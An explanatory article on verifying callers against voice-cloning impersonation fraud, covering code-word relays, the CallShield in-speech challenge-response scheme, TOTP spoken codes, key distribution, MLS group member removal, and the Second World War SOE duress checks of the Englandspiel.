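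This is a relay. Marcus asked a fresh question, and Helen answered a genuine question from someone who sounded like him. The criminals never saw the list, so changing it every morning wouldn't have stopped them. The US Army's 15-second limit on radio replies might not have stopped them either, since two people at keyboards can pass on a single word faster than that.

The relay works because the answer "violin" isn't tied to the $40,000. Marcus can't fix this by asking the false Helen, "What goes with glacier, for forty thousand dollars to the printers?" The accomplice would leave out the words about the money when he asked the real Helen.

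Marcus needs to repeat the request to Helen over a channel the impostor can't alter. He can hang up, call her on the number he already has and say, "You want me to send $40,000 to Northgate Printing, to the account ending 4417. Is that right?" Helen has never heard of the payment and tells him so. If her line is busy, he should wait, because she may be talking to the accomplice.

The exact details matter because Helen may have a real payment in mind. If she had approved $4,000 for the same printers that morning, she might say yes to "Is the printing payment all right?" If she heard the exact details, she would notice the extra zero, or an account number that didn't match the invoice. It would be safer still for Marcus to ask her how much she wants to send and to whom, since a distracted person can agree to a figure without taking it in.

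The second channel must also be out of the impostor's reach. If he has linked a device to Helen's Signal account, he may be able to read Marcus's message and answer it before she does. In that case an ordinary phone call is safer, and walking to her office is safer still.

Criminals have a reason to prevent a second call. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), which covers a much broader kind of fraud, reports that some scammers keep victims on the phone throughout and urge them not to tell relatives, banks or the police. The bureau received nearly 61,000 complaints about such schemes between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. If the false Helen tells Marcus to stay on the line until the transfer has gone through, he should hang up and ring the real Helen.

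## CallShield and separate keys for each pair of members

A code word is more likely to leak when more people share it, and a leak endangers all of them. A separate secret for each pair of members would limit the damage. Nobody in a group of 300 can memorise 299 secrets, but a phone can easily store them. In January 2026, researchers in Qatar described CallShield, software that uses a stored secret, or key, to check a caller during an ordinary voice call. It needs no internet connection or help from the telephone company.

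### A question and answer between two phones

Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, divide the check into four messages, which the phones exchange while their owners talk. If Ana calls Ruth, it works like this:

1. Some time before the call, Ana and Ruth put the same secret key on both phones, for example when they meet. A bank could do this when a customer registers.
2. When Ana calls, her phone sends a start signal, which is a fixed pattern such as 10110010.
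3. Ruth's phone replies with a challenge made of 64 fresh random bits and a 64-bit number for the session.
4. Ana's phone combines the challenge with the key and sends back a 128-bit answer.
5. Ruth's phone does the same calculation with its own copy of the key. If the results match, it accepts the caller and sends a finish signal.

The calculation in steps 4 and 5 is a keyed checksum called HMAC-SHA256. Anyone can calculate an ordinary checksum, such as the last digit of a bank card number, which helps to catch typing errors. HMAC-SHA256 mixes in a secret key, so only someone who has the key can get the right result. Changing a single bit of the challenge produces a completely different result, and an eavesdropper can't work backwards from the result to the key. CallShield keeps half of the 256 bits:

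answer = first 128 bits of HMAC-SHA256(key, random bits + session number)

The plus sign here means the phone joins the two numbers end to end. An impostor without the key has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing the answer, which is negligible. Replaying an answer from an earlier call doesn't help him either, because Ruth's phone chooses new random bits for each call.

The check protects only the person who answers. The finish signal contains no keyed checksum, so an impostor who picks up in Ruth's place could send it too. To check Ruth as well, the phones would have to repeat the exchange in the other direction.

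### One bit in every 40 milliseconds

CallShield hides the messages in the speech. A neural network cuts the speaker's voice into 40-millisecond slices and adds to each a faint sound that stands for 0 or 1. A second network on the other phone detects these sounds. At one bit per slice, the phones can send 25 bits a second.

At that speed, 64 random bits would take about 2.6 seconds to send. The real challenge takes eight times as long. The session number doubles its length to 128 bits, and because the receiving phone misreads many bits, CallShield adds spare bits that bring the total to 511. The phone can then reconstruct the message even if it misreads up to 55 of the 511 bits. Another 15 bits mark where each message begins.

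| Message | Sender | Bits sent | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start signal | Ana's phone | 46 | 1.8 |
| Challenge | Ruth's phone | 526 | 21.0 |
| Answer | Ana's phone | 526 | 21.0 |
| Finish signal | Ruth's phone | 46 | 1.8 |
| Total | | 1,144 | 45.8 |

In tests, the exchange took 54.8 seconds when every message got through the first time. The extra nine seconds presumably come from the fixed pauses the designers added to help the phones line up their messages.

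That is a long time to keep a caller talking without agreeing to anything. Ruth also has to do some of the talking, because her phone hides the challenge in her voice and can hide very little in silence. But she may mostly listen if her daughter seems to be sobbing about a car crash.

### Tests on recorded conversations

Rabhi and colleagues trained and tested CallShield on about 260 hours of American telephone conversations between 543 speakers, keeping a fifth for the final test. They simulated a phone line by adding short delays, noise, echo and filters that removed some frequencies.

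On clean recordings, the whole exchange succeeded on the first attempt 86% of the time. If a message failed, the software resent it with a stronger hidden sound, and 99.2% of exchanges succeeded within three attempts. The worst filter, applied to a fifth of the audio, cut the first-attempt rate to 62%, but 95% of exchanges still succeeded within three attempts. No caller without the key passed, as expected given the odds of guessing a 128-bit answer.

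Individual bits are much less reliable. At the normal strength, the receiving software read 92% of them correctly on clean audio. If the errors fell at random, only 26% of 16-bit messages would arrive intact (0.92¹⁶), but 67% did, so the errors must cluster in some stretches of speech and leave others almost untouched. This clustering is a problem for long messages. A 511-bit message with 8% errors has about 41, safely below the limit of 55, but a pause or a few long, low vowels can push the total over that limit. Rabhi and colleagues list such bursts of errors among the system's limitations.

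CallShield reports that exchanges with one retry took 61.5 seconds on average, and that the slowest of all took 106 seconds. The average looks low, because repeating a challenge takes 21 seconds by itself and, by the paper's count, about two-thirds of first-attempt failures happened at the challenge or the answer.

The hidden sounds hardly affected the measured audio quality. Clean speech scored 4.44 on PESQ, a sound quality scale with a maximum of about 4.5, and 0.991 out of 1 on STOI, which estimates how easily people can understand the words. Software produced both scores, and the team reports no test with human listeners. Hiding a bit took 12 milliseconds on average and reading one took 4, on a computer limited to roughly the power of a phone. The team aims to keep the total delay below 200 milliseconds, because people start to talk over each other at longer delays.

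Nobody used CallShield on a real call, which is the biggest gap. Mobile networks compress speech with software that discards sounds people are unlikely to notice, and many phones also remove background noise. The simulated filters imitate only some of this, so the 99.2% figure is probably too high for real calls.

CallShield also isn't quite the first of its kind, although its designers say it is. Ten years earlier, *AuthLoop* (Reaves, Blue and Traynor, 2016) authenticated telephone calls entirely within the voice channel, using a modem that needed about nine seconds. CallShield adds the ability to send the data underneath a live conversation.

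### The same idea over a data connection

A phone with a data connection can do this much faster. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a check that Google began releasing in June. When Ana calls Ruth, Ana's phone also sends Ruth's phone a silent, end-to-end encrypted confirmation through RCS, the successor to text messaging. If the confirmation is missing, Ruth's phone contacts Ana's. If Ana's phone replies that it isn't making a call, Ruth sees a warning to hang up.

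The check is on by default, so Ruth doesn't have to remember to ask for anything. But both people need Google's phone app, a fairly recent version of Android and RCS. Samsung may adopt the same method. Mehta (2026), in *Samsung’s Phone app could start checking if calls from contacts are being spoofed*, found code for it in Samsung's phone app in November, though the company may never release the feature. According to that code, each check uses up to 48 bytes of data, which CallShield would need more than 15 seconds to send.

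The Samsung version works only for saved contacts, and Google's also checks for calls that falsely show a contact's number. Neither would help Ruth if "Ana" called from an unknown number and said she had lost her phone.

### Reading a code aloud

Two people can get much of the same protection from an app they may already have. *Pairwise Authentication of Humans* (2025), a post on cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes a web page that helps two people at one computer link their authenticator apps, as the Scientific American editor and his brother did. When Ana later calls, Ruth asks for all six digits from Ana's app and compares them with those in her own.

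Both apps calculate the code from the key and the time, by a method that M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, set out:

T = number of complete 30-second periods since the start of 1970
code = last six digits of a number taken from HMAC(key, T)

The phones don't need to communicate, because they have the same key and their clocks agree. The method builds on an earlier one, *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005). In that paper's worked example, the checksum gives the number 1,357,872,921, and the code is its last six digits, 872921.

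The 2005 paper also gives a formula for an impostor's chance of guessing a code:

chance = s × v / 10⁶

where s is the number of codes the listener would accept and v is the number of guesses. One guess at one code has a 1 in a million chance. Suppose Ruth also accepts the previous code, in case Ana's changed while she was reading it out, and allows a second try. The chance is then 4 in a million, or 1 in 250,000. A website can lock an account after several wrong codes, but Ruth has to enforce the limit herself.

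Ana and Ruth see the same six digits, so whoever reads them out first gives them away, as with a static code word. They can avoid this by reading half each, like the two brothers. Ana could also read the current code and Ruth the next one, although that means waiting up to 30 seconds. SlashID, an identity-security company, describes a version that gives each person a separate key, so they read out different codes.

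Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out other problems. The code shows only that the caller has Ana's phone or a copy of the key, so the caller may not be Ana. One reader keeps his codes on two devices and a picture of the original key in a password manager, which gives an intruder several places to look. Another imagined a traveller who has lost everything, including his phone, and needs money. A third thought a caller could answer a request for the code with "But it's an emergency!"

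On the other hand, Ana can read out a code on a crowded train, because an overheard code works for at most a minute if Ruth accepts only the current code and the one before it.

### What a thief gets from one phone

A thief who copies all the keys on Ben's phone can call Ruth and pass as Ben. He can also call Ben and pass as Ruth, since Ruth and Ben hold the same key. If the whole family shared one code word, he could also call Ruth and pass as Ana, but with separate keys he can't, because Ben's phone never contained the key that Ruth and Ana share.

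The benefit is greater in a large group. With 300 members, Ben's phone holds 299 keys, about 0.7% of the total. If three members lose their keys in a year, about 2% of the pairs are at risk, and the rest can keep using their keys.

Pairwise keys also make leaks easier to trace than the US Army's identical authentication sheets did. If an impostor passes a check as Ana on a call to Ruth, he must have either got hold of Ana's or Ruth's copy of the key or tricked one of their phones into answering for him.

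### 44,850 keys for 300 people

Each of N people needs a key with N − 1 others. Multiplying these counts every pair twice, so the number of keys is

N(N − 1) / 2

With a separate key for each pair of members, six people need 15 keys and 1,000 people need nearly 500,000 (Schneier, 1996, *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*). A family of five needs 10 keys, and a group of 300 needs 44,850. Each new member of that group would have to exchange at least 300 more.

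Storage is no problem, since 299 keys of the length that the 2005 paper recommends take up about six kilobytes. Exchanging them is the hard part. If the whole group splits into pairs and changes partners every five minutes, it takes nearly 25 hours for everyone to meet everyone else.

Few groups need every key, though. Most of an official's 300 contacts never call one another about anything sensitive. If they only need to check calls from the office, the office can exchange one key with each of them, or 300 in all. A family can do all ten exchanges over lunch. All 44,850 keys make sense only if any member might call any other with an urgent request, as in a company where staff move between teams.

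### One directory with 300 keys

A company like that can use a central server that shares a different secret key with each employee. When Ana wants to call Ruth, the server creates a new key for the two of them and sends each a copy that only she can decrypt. Three hundred employees then need 300 long-term keys. Kerberos, a login system that many organisations run on their internal networks, works similarly.

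The server becomes an excellent target because it holds enough information "to impersonate anyone to anyone", according to lecture slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). It also has to be online most of the time, so an attacker who can't break into it may still be able to stop everyone from making checked calls. O'Reilly's *Protecting Your KDC*, a guide to securing the Kerberos server, points out that one machine is easier to guard than many, but a break-in compromises everybody.

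The same danger exists when a company's server holds the keys for spoken codes. *Time-Based One-Time Passwords for Phone Support*, from the internet company Cloudflare, describes such codes for customers who call the company's emergency line. A key stolen from one customer can't be used to impersonate another, but a thief who copied all the keys from the server could impersonate any customer. Some servers avoid storing thousands of keys by calculating each one from a single master key. M'Raihi and colleagues warned in 2005 that anyone who stole the master key could recreate all the others, and the company would have to replace them.

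A directory of public keys avoids storing secrets in one place. Each member has a private key, which stays on their phone, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. Ana's phone signs Ruth's challenge with Ana's private key, and Ruth's phone checks the signature with Ana's public key. A thief gets nothing useful by copying the directory, but if he can edit it, he can replace Ana's public key with his own and pass as Ana to anyone who looks her up.

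| System for 300 members | Long-term keys | A thief copies one member's keys | A thief controls the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key for each pair | 44,850 secret keys | He can pose as that member, or as anyone to that member | There is no centre |
| Central server | 300 secret keys | The same | He can pose as anyone to anyone |
| Public directory | 300 private keys, each with a public one | He can pose as that member | He can pose as anyone whose entry he changes |

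The third column's entry for the central server is based on a warning in GNU's *Environmental Assumptions*, part of a Kerberos manual, that someone with a member's key can impersonate that member, or impersonate any server to that member.

In *BVI*, Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose a public directory for banks and other organisations that ring people they have never met. The customer's phone sends a random challenge, the bank signs it, and the phone looks up the bank's public key on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record maintained by many computers. They concede that a signed list on an ordinary website would work almost as well, but whoever ran the site could quietly restore an old version in which a stolen key was still valid. Somebody watching a public log that allows additions but no deletions could detect this. A company directory could also use such a log to alert Ana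 whenever her entry changed. The BVI prototype passed all 27 automated tests, which used a simulated blockchain and no real calls.

### Stolen phones, coerced owners and joined calls

None of these systems can identify who is holding the phone. The developer of the tool on Schneier's blog warns, on a page copied by uithub, that "all bets are off" if a thief gets past the phone's lock. The thief doesn't need to extract the keys. He can call Ruth from Ana's phone in Ana's cloned voice, and CallShield will confirm that the call comes from the right phone.

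M'Raihi and colleagues suggested in 2005 that a device could mix a PIN into the key each time it generates a code, so that a thief who didn't know the PIN would get the wrong codes. This wouldn't help if the thief was also holding Ana and could make her enter the PIN.

A relay is harder to carry out against CallShield than against a spoken code. An impostor on the phone to both women can ask Ana for her six digits and read them to Ruth within 30 seconds. With CallShield, only the phone that makes the call answers a challenge, so he needs Ana to call him. He might text her that her mother has a new number. If Ana saves it under Ruth's name, and her phone chooses keys by name, her next call to "Mum" will reach him but use the key she shares with Ruth. He then calls Ruth, with Ana's number showing on her screen, and joins the two calls. If the hidden bits survive passing through both calls,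 Ruth's phone accepts the caller. A minute later, he cuts Ana off and continues in her cloned voice.

CallShield's designers assume that nobody can hijack a call in progress, and the software doesn't check speech after the finish signal. *AuthentiCall*, an older system by Reaves, Blue and colleagues, does check for tampering during a call by comparing the audio at both ends. It caught 99% of tampering and added at most 1.4 seconds to the time a call took to connect. But according to Pothapala and colleagues, it relies on a central service and a separate data channel, both of which CallShield's designers wanted to avoid.

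For payments, the phones could include the request in the checksum. Before answering Marcus's challenge, Helen's phone would display "$40,000 to Northgate Printing, account ending 4417" and wait for her to approve it. An accomplice who changed the amount on her screen would get an answer that didn't match the payment Marcus was about to make. With CallShield, the answer covers only the random bits and the session number, so Marcus would still have to call Helen back.

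## Removing a member from a large group with Messaging Layer Security

If every pair of members has its own key, a group can remove someone without replacing any keys, because the others delete the ones they share with that person. A group that relies on one code word has to give every remaining member a new one. Suppose 300 people, including Senator Helen, know her office's code word, and she learns that one of them, Victor, has sold it to a fraudster.

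### 298 telephone calls

Helen chooses a new word and has to tell 298 people without telling Victor. If each call takes three minutes, she needs 894 minutes, or almost 15 hours. If she first calls nine of her staff and the ten of them divide up the remaining calls, they finish in just under two hours. In a telephone tree, where everyone who has heard the word keeps calling others, the number of people who know it doubles every three minutes, and everyone but Victor knows it within 27 minutes.

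Those times assume that everyone answers. In a telephone tree, one person who doesn't answer can cut off everyone they were meant to call, and Helen may not find out. She also has to tell people why Victor isn't on the list, or a kind colleague may notice that he wasn't called and give him the code word.

Until the calls are finished, some members have the new word and others the old one. If a share f of the group has the new word, the chance that a random caller and listener have different words is

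2f(1 − f)

This peaks at 50% when half the group has heard the new word. A listener with the new word can't tell the fraudster from a colleague who hasn't had the call yet, since both say the old word. A listener with only the old word accepts the fraudster and may turn away a colleague who gives the new one. If Helen makes all the calls herself, the fraudster can still fool more than half the group after seven hours.

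She can reduce the damage by starting with the people who can do the most harm. If a dozen people approve payments, she can reach them all in 36 minutes. She can also cancel the old word for everyone with a single group message. "Stop accepting the office word" contains no secret, so it doesn't matter if Victor reads it, but an impostor can send the same message.

### A tree of keys

With one message, software can replace a group's secret for everyone except Victor. *RFC 9420*, by Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, describes a way to do this called Messaging Layer Security (MLS), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a standard in July 2023. The members' phones share a group key, mainly for encrypting messages, and calculate a new one whenever somebody joins or leaves. According to a thesis by Cueto Noval (2026), many messaging apps had limited groups to roughly 1,000 people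 because their older methods were inefficient for larger ones, and this motivated the new standard.

MLS arranges the members at the bottom of a tree. This one has eight members, including Ana (A), Ben (B), Carl (C) and Dina (D):

```
                  ALL
            /            \
        ABCD              EFGH
       /    \            /    \
     AB      CD        EF      GH
    /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
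   A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

Each position has a public key and a matching private key. Every member has all the public keys, so any member can encrypt a message for any position. But members have private keys only for their own position and those on the path from it to the top. Carl has the private keys for C, CD, ABCD and ALL. The four members on the right can read a message encrypted for EFGH, but Carl can't.

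Key trees are older than MLS. *Analysis of the various key management algorithms and new proposal* (2009) describes a version in which a central server shares a key with each member and helps run the tree. In MLS, the phones create the keys themselves, and the server that delivers their messages doesn't have the group key.

Suppose Ana removes Carl:

1. Ana's phone deletes Carl's place and empties CD, ABCD and ALL, because Carl has the private keys for those positions.
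2. It makes a new key for Ana and a random secret for AB. From the AB secret it calculates one for ABCD, and from that one for ALL. Nobody can do these calculations in reverse. Each secret also produces a new pair of keys for its position.
3. It encrypts the AB secret for Ben, the ABCD secret for Dina and the ALL secret for EFGH.
4. It sends all this to the group in one message, called a commit. Ben's phone decrypts the AB secret and calculates the other two. Dina's starts from ABCD, and the four phones on the right decrypt the ALL secret directly.
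5. Every phone combines a value calculated from the new ALL secret with one saved from the previous group key. The result is the new group key.

The tree now looks like this, with a star for each new key and a dash for each empty position:

```
                  ALL*
            /            \
        ABCD*             EFGH
       /    \            /    \
     AB*     -         EF      GH
    /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
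   A*   B  -    D    E    F  G    H
```

Ana's phone encrypted three secrets to reach six people. Carl may also receive the commit, but he can't decrypt any of the secrets because he has no private key for Ben's place, Dina's place or EFGH.

### The cost for 300 members

Imagine a tree with a member in every place and a key at every position. It has d levels above the members, and the paths upwards from the remover and the removed member first meet k levels up. The number of encryptions is then

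(d − 1) + (k − 1) = d + k − 2

Suppose the tree has d levels, and the remover's and removed member's paths meet k levels up. The remover's phone encrypts once for each of the d − 1 branches that don't contain the removed member, and k − 1 more times to reach everyone else in the branch that does, for a total of d + k − 2. Ana and Carl are in a tree with three levels and their paths meet two levels up, at ABCD, so the phone makes 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 encryptions.

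The number of places in a tree is always a power of two, so 300 members need a tree with 512 places and nine levels. Since k ranges from 1 to 9, a removal from a full tree of that size takes between 8 and 16 encryptions. Helen's tree has 212 empty places. If members fill it from the left and no keys are missing, most removals take 13 to 15 encryptions and none takes more than 15. Encrypting the new secret separately for each person would take 298 encryptions.

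Sending a new key takes more encryptions when positions higher in the tree are empty. If E had removed Carl instead of Ana, ABCD would have stayed empty until Ana, Ben or Dina next sent a commit. Until then, anyone on the right who wanted to reach Ana, Ben and Dina would have to encrypt once for AB and once for Dina. In *Analysis of Efficiency of the Messaging Layer Security protocol in Experimental Settings*, Soler, Dafonte and colleagues (2025) show that refreshing the group key for eight members takes from three encryptions in a complete tree to seven when all the positions between the members and the top are empty.

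New groups have many gaps, because the person who creates one can't know the private keys for positions above other people. The Stack's *RFC 9420 aka Messaging Layer Security (MLS)*, an overview by developers who worked on the standard, says that MLS becomes efficient only after a "short warm-up period". Gaps also appear when several people propose new keys for themselves and one member combines the proposals in a single commit. *Continuous Group-Key Agreement* (Auerbach, Cueto Noval and colleagues, 2025) shows that with just one such proposal per commit, the expected number of encryptions per commit in a group of N people exceeds the square root of N, and that it approaches N with more proposals.

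Even in the worst case, removing a member would take little computing time for Helen's office. In tests by Soler and colleagues, creating a commit took roughly 2 to 6 milliseconds in a group of 100 and 6 to 14 in a group of 750. With 10,000 members and nearly every upper position in the tree empty, cryptography still accounted for only about 10% of the time. Storing and checking the tree took most of the rest, and that work grows in proportion to the group. A group of 300 could probably manage without a tree. Helen saves 15 hours because her phone sends the new secret and the other phones install it without anybody having to talk.

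The period of confusion is also much shorter. The longest delivery delay Soler and colleagues measured was about 0.3 seconds, although their simulated phones and server shared a local network. Discord, which uses MLS to encrypt voice and video calls, allows for slower connections. A person who leaves a Discord call could decrypt what the others say for up to about two more seconds, but Discord's server stops sending it to them. The remaining participants keep old keys for up to ten seconds to decrypt sound and video still in transit. Discord said it would support only end-to-end encrypted calls in direct messages from 1 March 2026, so this kind of removal is now routine.

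### Two words from each new key

A group key is a string of bits too long to say on a call, but phones could turn it into a code word. The design below is an illustration, and a limited search found no product that works this way.

MLS includes an "exporter", a function that lets an app derive extra secrets from the current group key. The office's app could give the exporter the label "spoken phrase" and treat the result as a large number X. With a list of 7,776 words, numbered from 0, it would calculate:

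n = remainder when X is divided by 7,776²
first word = n ÷ 7,776, rounded down
second word = remainder when n is divided by 7,776

If n is 25,318,407, the phrase is words 3,255 and 7,527. Every member's phone does the same calculation and shows the same two words, perhaps "walnut ferry". When Helen removes Victor, the other phones switch to a new phrase that Victor can't calculate.

There are 7,776², or about 60 million, possible two-word phrases. One word would be enough against a single caller, who gets only a guess or two. But an impostor who tried two guesses on each of 299 members would have a 7.7% chance of guessing a one-word code. With two words, the chance is about 1 in 100,000.

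Someone who overhears "walnut ferry" can't derive the group key from it, but he can repeat the phrase until it changes. Any member who suspects that someone has overheard it can send a commit that removes nobody, which gives the group a new key and therefore a new phrase. Like any group secret, the phrase doesn't show which member is speaking.

The phrase might also change too often to remember. Barnes and colleagues recommend that members refresh their keys every few hours or days. If all 300 members did this once a day in separate commits, the phrase would change about every five minutes. Members would have to read it from the screen, and two people on a call might briefly see different phrases. The app could display the previous phrase for a minute after a routine refresh. After a removal, it should hide the previous phrase at once because the removed member knows it.

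Discord has a similar-looking feature, which a developer page on Tessl lists as a "voice privacy code" for verifying encrypted calls. MLS itself provides a value called the epoch authenticator. Members can compare it, perhaps by meeting and looking at each other's screens, to check that nobody is impersonating one of them within the group. A spoken phrase would instead have to stay secret from outsiders and let a member prove membership on an ordinary phone call.

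### Intruders who keep their access

Helen can remove Victor only because she found out about him. If a thief secretly copies the keys from Carl's phone, nobody has a reason to remove Carl. MLS still gives some protection, since the copied keys stop working once Carl's phone refreshes its keys. But a thief who takes an active part in the group can send refreshes in Carl's name. Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues explain in *RFC 9750*, a companion document on building systems with MLS, that the others then need to remove Carl's device to make their messages secret again.

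Removing the wrong phone doesn't help. If Victor's accomplice has put malware on Dina's phone, that phone remains a member, receives the new key and shows the intruder the new phrase. Discord likewise doesn't guarantee who is acting if an intruder has compromised a participant's device.

MLS also treats each device as a separate member. If Victor uses a phone, a tablet and a laptop, Helen has to remove all three. She may have to cancel his digital credentials too, because in a group that lets people add themselves, a thief with his signing key could rejoin under his name.

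A phone that is switched off doesn't receive the commit, so a colleague who answers a call after a long flight, before her phone has updated, may still see the old phrase and accept it from Victor. A dishonest server could cause the same problem by withholding the commit from certain members. The app could reduce this risk by hiding the phrase whenever the phone hasn't recently been in contact with the group, although a dishonest server might get round that. Beurdouche and colleagues recommend removing members who stay inactive for too long, since their phones may hold old keys that a thief could use.

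### Who may remove whom

MLS lets any member remove any other unless the app adds its own restrictions. If someone steals Carl's phone, Dina can remove it from the group as soon as she notices, but the thief can also use it to remove Dina. If their commits arrive at about the same time, the group can accept only one, and the app may simply choose the one that reached the server first.

Letting only Helen remove people would prevent that race, but then nobody could remove a thief who had her phone. *Multicast Key Agreement, Revisited* proposes a more efficient design for groups in which one member makes all the additions and removals. Helen's office hardly needs the extra efficiency, and relying on one person is a serious weakness if criminals are likely to imitate that person.

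It would be safer to have three administrators and require two of them to remove someone. MLS already separates a proposal to remove a member from the commit that carries it out, so the app could require a different administrator for each step. The thief would then need two administrators' phones, and the office could still act if one of the three was asleep. Every member's app would have to enforce this rule the same way. Otherwise some phones would accept a removal that others rejected, and the two groups would end up with different keys.

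The office should restrict removals but still let ordinary members refresh their own keys. Soler and colleagues point out that if only a few administrators send commits, gaps build up in the tree and commits become larger. Members who never refresh their keys also give a thief more time to use any that are stolen.

A member can't complete their own removal, because someone who stays in the group has to send the commit. If a thief takes Marcus's phone on a Saturday night, Marcus needs to know which administrators are on duty and how to convince them of who he is.

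### A false revocation

Suppose Helen's office still uses an ordinary code word, "harbour". An impostor who doesn't know it rings Marcus, her finance manager, using a clone of her voice. The impostor says that Victor has sold the word and that nobody should accept it any more, then tells Marcus to pass on a new word, "granite", to the five people who approve payments.

Marcus would normally ask for the office word, but if the story is true, a fraudster also knows "harbour", so asking seems pointless. The impostor has invented an emergency that excuses him from the check. Marcus might have the same difficulty with a genuine warning from Helen. Similarly, an army unit can't safely use a captured authentication sheet to warn others that the enemy has it.

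Marcus rings the five colleagues, and they adopt the impostor's word, "granite". Marcus's voice and number are genuine, so calling him back wouldn't expose the lie. An hour later the impostor, who never had to discover the real word, calls one of them as Helen, says "granite" and asks for $40,000. When the real Helen rings and says "harbour", her staff refuse to talk to her.

A few rules would stop this:

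1. **Anyone may cancel a word, but nobody may announce a new one on an incoming call.** After a cancellation, members use callbacks. A false alarm then wastes time, but it doesn't give the impostor a word that works.
2. **Members collect the new word themselves,** in person or through a callback.
3. **Two named people must confirm the change separately.** A thief with Helen's unlocked phone could answer Marcus's first callback in her voice, but he couldn't also answer the call to her deputy.
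4. **People pass on the instruction to check, never the word.** Marcus tells his colleagues to ring Helen and her deputy, so his mistake doesn't become theirs.

Helen and her deputy couldn't take 298 calls each in a morning, so a large office would need team leaders whose numbers the members already have. The leaders would check with both Helen and her deputy, and everybody else would ring their own team leader.

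The office could also hand out a reserve word in advance. If someone overhears "harbour", a warning to switch to the reserve is enough, so nobody has to say a new word on the phone. An impostor could trigger the switch with a false warning, but he wouldn't learn the reserve word from it. A reserve word can't exclude Victor, because he received it along with everyone else.

When phrases come from a group key, members can follow a simpler rule: believe the phrase on their screen and ignore any phrase that a caller tells them to adopt. An impostor would then do better to target an administrator. He might call her in Marcus's voice, say he has lost his phone, and ask her to remove it from the group and add a new one. If she agrees, the impostor's phone receives the group key and the real Marcus can no longer warn the group through the app.

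The administrators can remove Marcus's old phone quickly, because they can restore it if the request was false, but they should immediately call his old number to find out whether he still has that phone. Before they add the new phone, one of them should meet him, or ask a colleague who is with him to confirm that it is his.

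## Duress signals that London ignored, 1942 to 1944

A group can remove a compromised member only if it learns that he is compromised, and sometimes only he can tell them. In the Second World War, Britain gave its secret radio operators a duress signal for this purpose. Dutch operators used it after the Germans caught them, but London kept sending agents.

The operators worked for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain set up in July 1940 to organise sabotage in occupied Europe. Each had a security check, usually a deliberate spelling mistake, to include in every coded message as a sign that all was well. If the Germans captured him and made him transmit, he was to signal by omission, leaving out the check to warn London.

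### Lauwers leaves out his mistake

Huub Lauwers parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941. His security check was a wrong letter at the 16th place in the message or at a multiple of 16, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*. The Germans arrested him in The Hague on 6 March 1942. He agreed to cooperate because his instructions allowed him to transmit for the enemy as long as he omitted the check. He falsely told his captors that his check was to write "stip" or "step" instead of "stop".

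He first sent three messages that he had coded before his arrest, with the real check in them. On 19 March he sent the first message written by the Germans and left the check out. Staff at MI6, the British intelligence service that then handled SOE's radio traffic, noticed the omission and told SOE. Charles Blizard, who ran SOE's Dutch section, blamed the omission on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or interference. He briefly put off sending an agent. Nol Baatsen parachuted in on the night of 27 March, and the Germans were waiting for him.

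Lauwers then wanted to stop. Hermann Giskes, the German military intelligence officer in charge, promised him that the Germans would not execute the captured agents, and Lauwers carried on. He also suspected that London had understood him and was feeding the Germans false information, as his instructors had told him it might. The delayed agent and some disappointing supply drops seemed to confirm this. London couldn't safely acknowledge the signal on a radio the Germans controlled, so Lauwers couldn't tell whether London was deceiving the Germans or had not acted on his signal.

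Blizard's section made things worse by mentioning the checks in its radio messages. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) reports that it told one operator, "You ought to use your security checks." After another captured operator, Han Jordaan, omitted his, London told him to train a new operator in using checks and not to forget his own. Giskes now knew something was missing and got the real check out of Jordaan.

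Lauwers says he also tried to spell out "caught" by sending "cau" in place of the standard code for "no more messages" and "ght" in place of the code for a change of frequency. The historian Loe de Jong thought the decoders probably never saw the two halves together, and they didn't pass such procedural letters on to the Dutch section. MI6 burned SOE's telegrams after the war, so this part of the story rests on Lauwers's word. The missing checks have better support, because a later head of the Dutch section confirmed them in 1945.

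### Fifty-four agents, or fifty-six

The Germans called the operation *Englandspiel*, the England game. London sent messages to the captured radios announcing when new agents would arrive, and Dutch policemen working for the Germans met the agents on the landing field, chatted with them and then handcuffed them. Most of the agents brought useful information, and several brought another radio.

One common count is that 54 SOE agents were captured and four of them survived. The British files that Lashmar and Staerck describe list 56 agents sent by October 1943. The Germans met 43 of them on landing, and eight of the 56 survived. The two counts may not conflict much, because the second includes agents the Germans failed to hold, such as George Dessing, who escaped a trap in an Amsterdam bar and eventually got back to England.

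Counts of the captured agents and transmitters differ. *Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002), a review of M.R.D. Foot's book on the Low Countries, gives over 50 agents and 18 transmitters. Foot, the best-known historian of SOE, had full access to the surviving papers for that book. His earlier history of SOE in France gives only 14 Dutch transmitters. Some totals also include MI6's agents, who made up eight of the 56 held at Haaren prison in August 1943. On any count, most of the captured agents died, many of them at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944.

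### Why a missing check looked ordinary

Agents who had not been captured also left out their checks. Georges Bégué transmitted from France "with distinction" for six months without bothering to use his, according to *SOE in France 1940–44* (Foot, 1966). SOE later made him signals officer of its French section, which may have led the section to take checks less seriously.

Accidental mistakes also hid the deliberate ones. A message could pick up errors during coding, transmission, reception, decoding and teleprinting. Foot reproduces a March 1944 message in which "police" became "polife". Its heading lists both of the operator's checks as missing, but Foot treats the message as genuine and thinks an experienced officer would have acted on it at once. Senior staff got used to skipping the headings.

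When capture is common, a missing security check can be worth acting on even if free operators often forget it. Suppose the Germans hold one operator in ten, captives always omit the check, and free operators forget it in one message out of five. If everyone sends equally often, 100 messages will include ten from captives and 18 from free operators who forgot the check. A message without the check then has a 10 in 28 chance, or 36%, of coming from a captive, which is too high a risk for anyone to parachute into a field.

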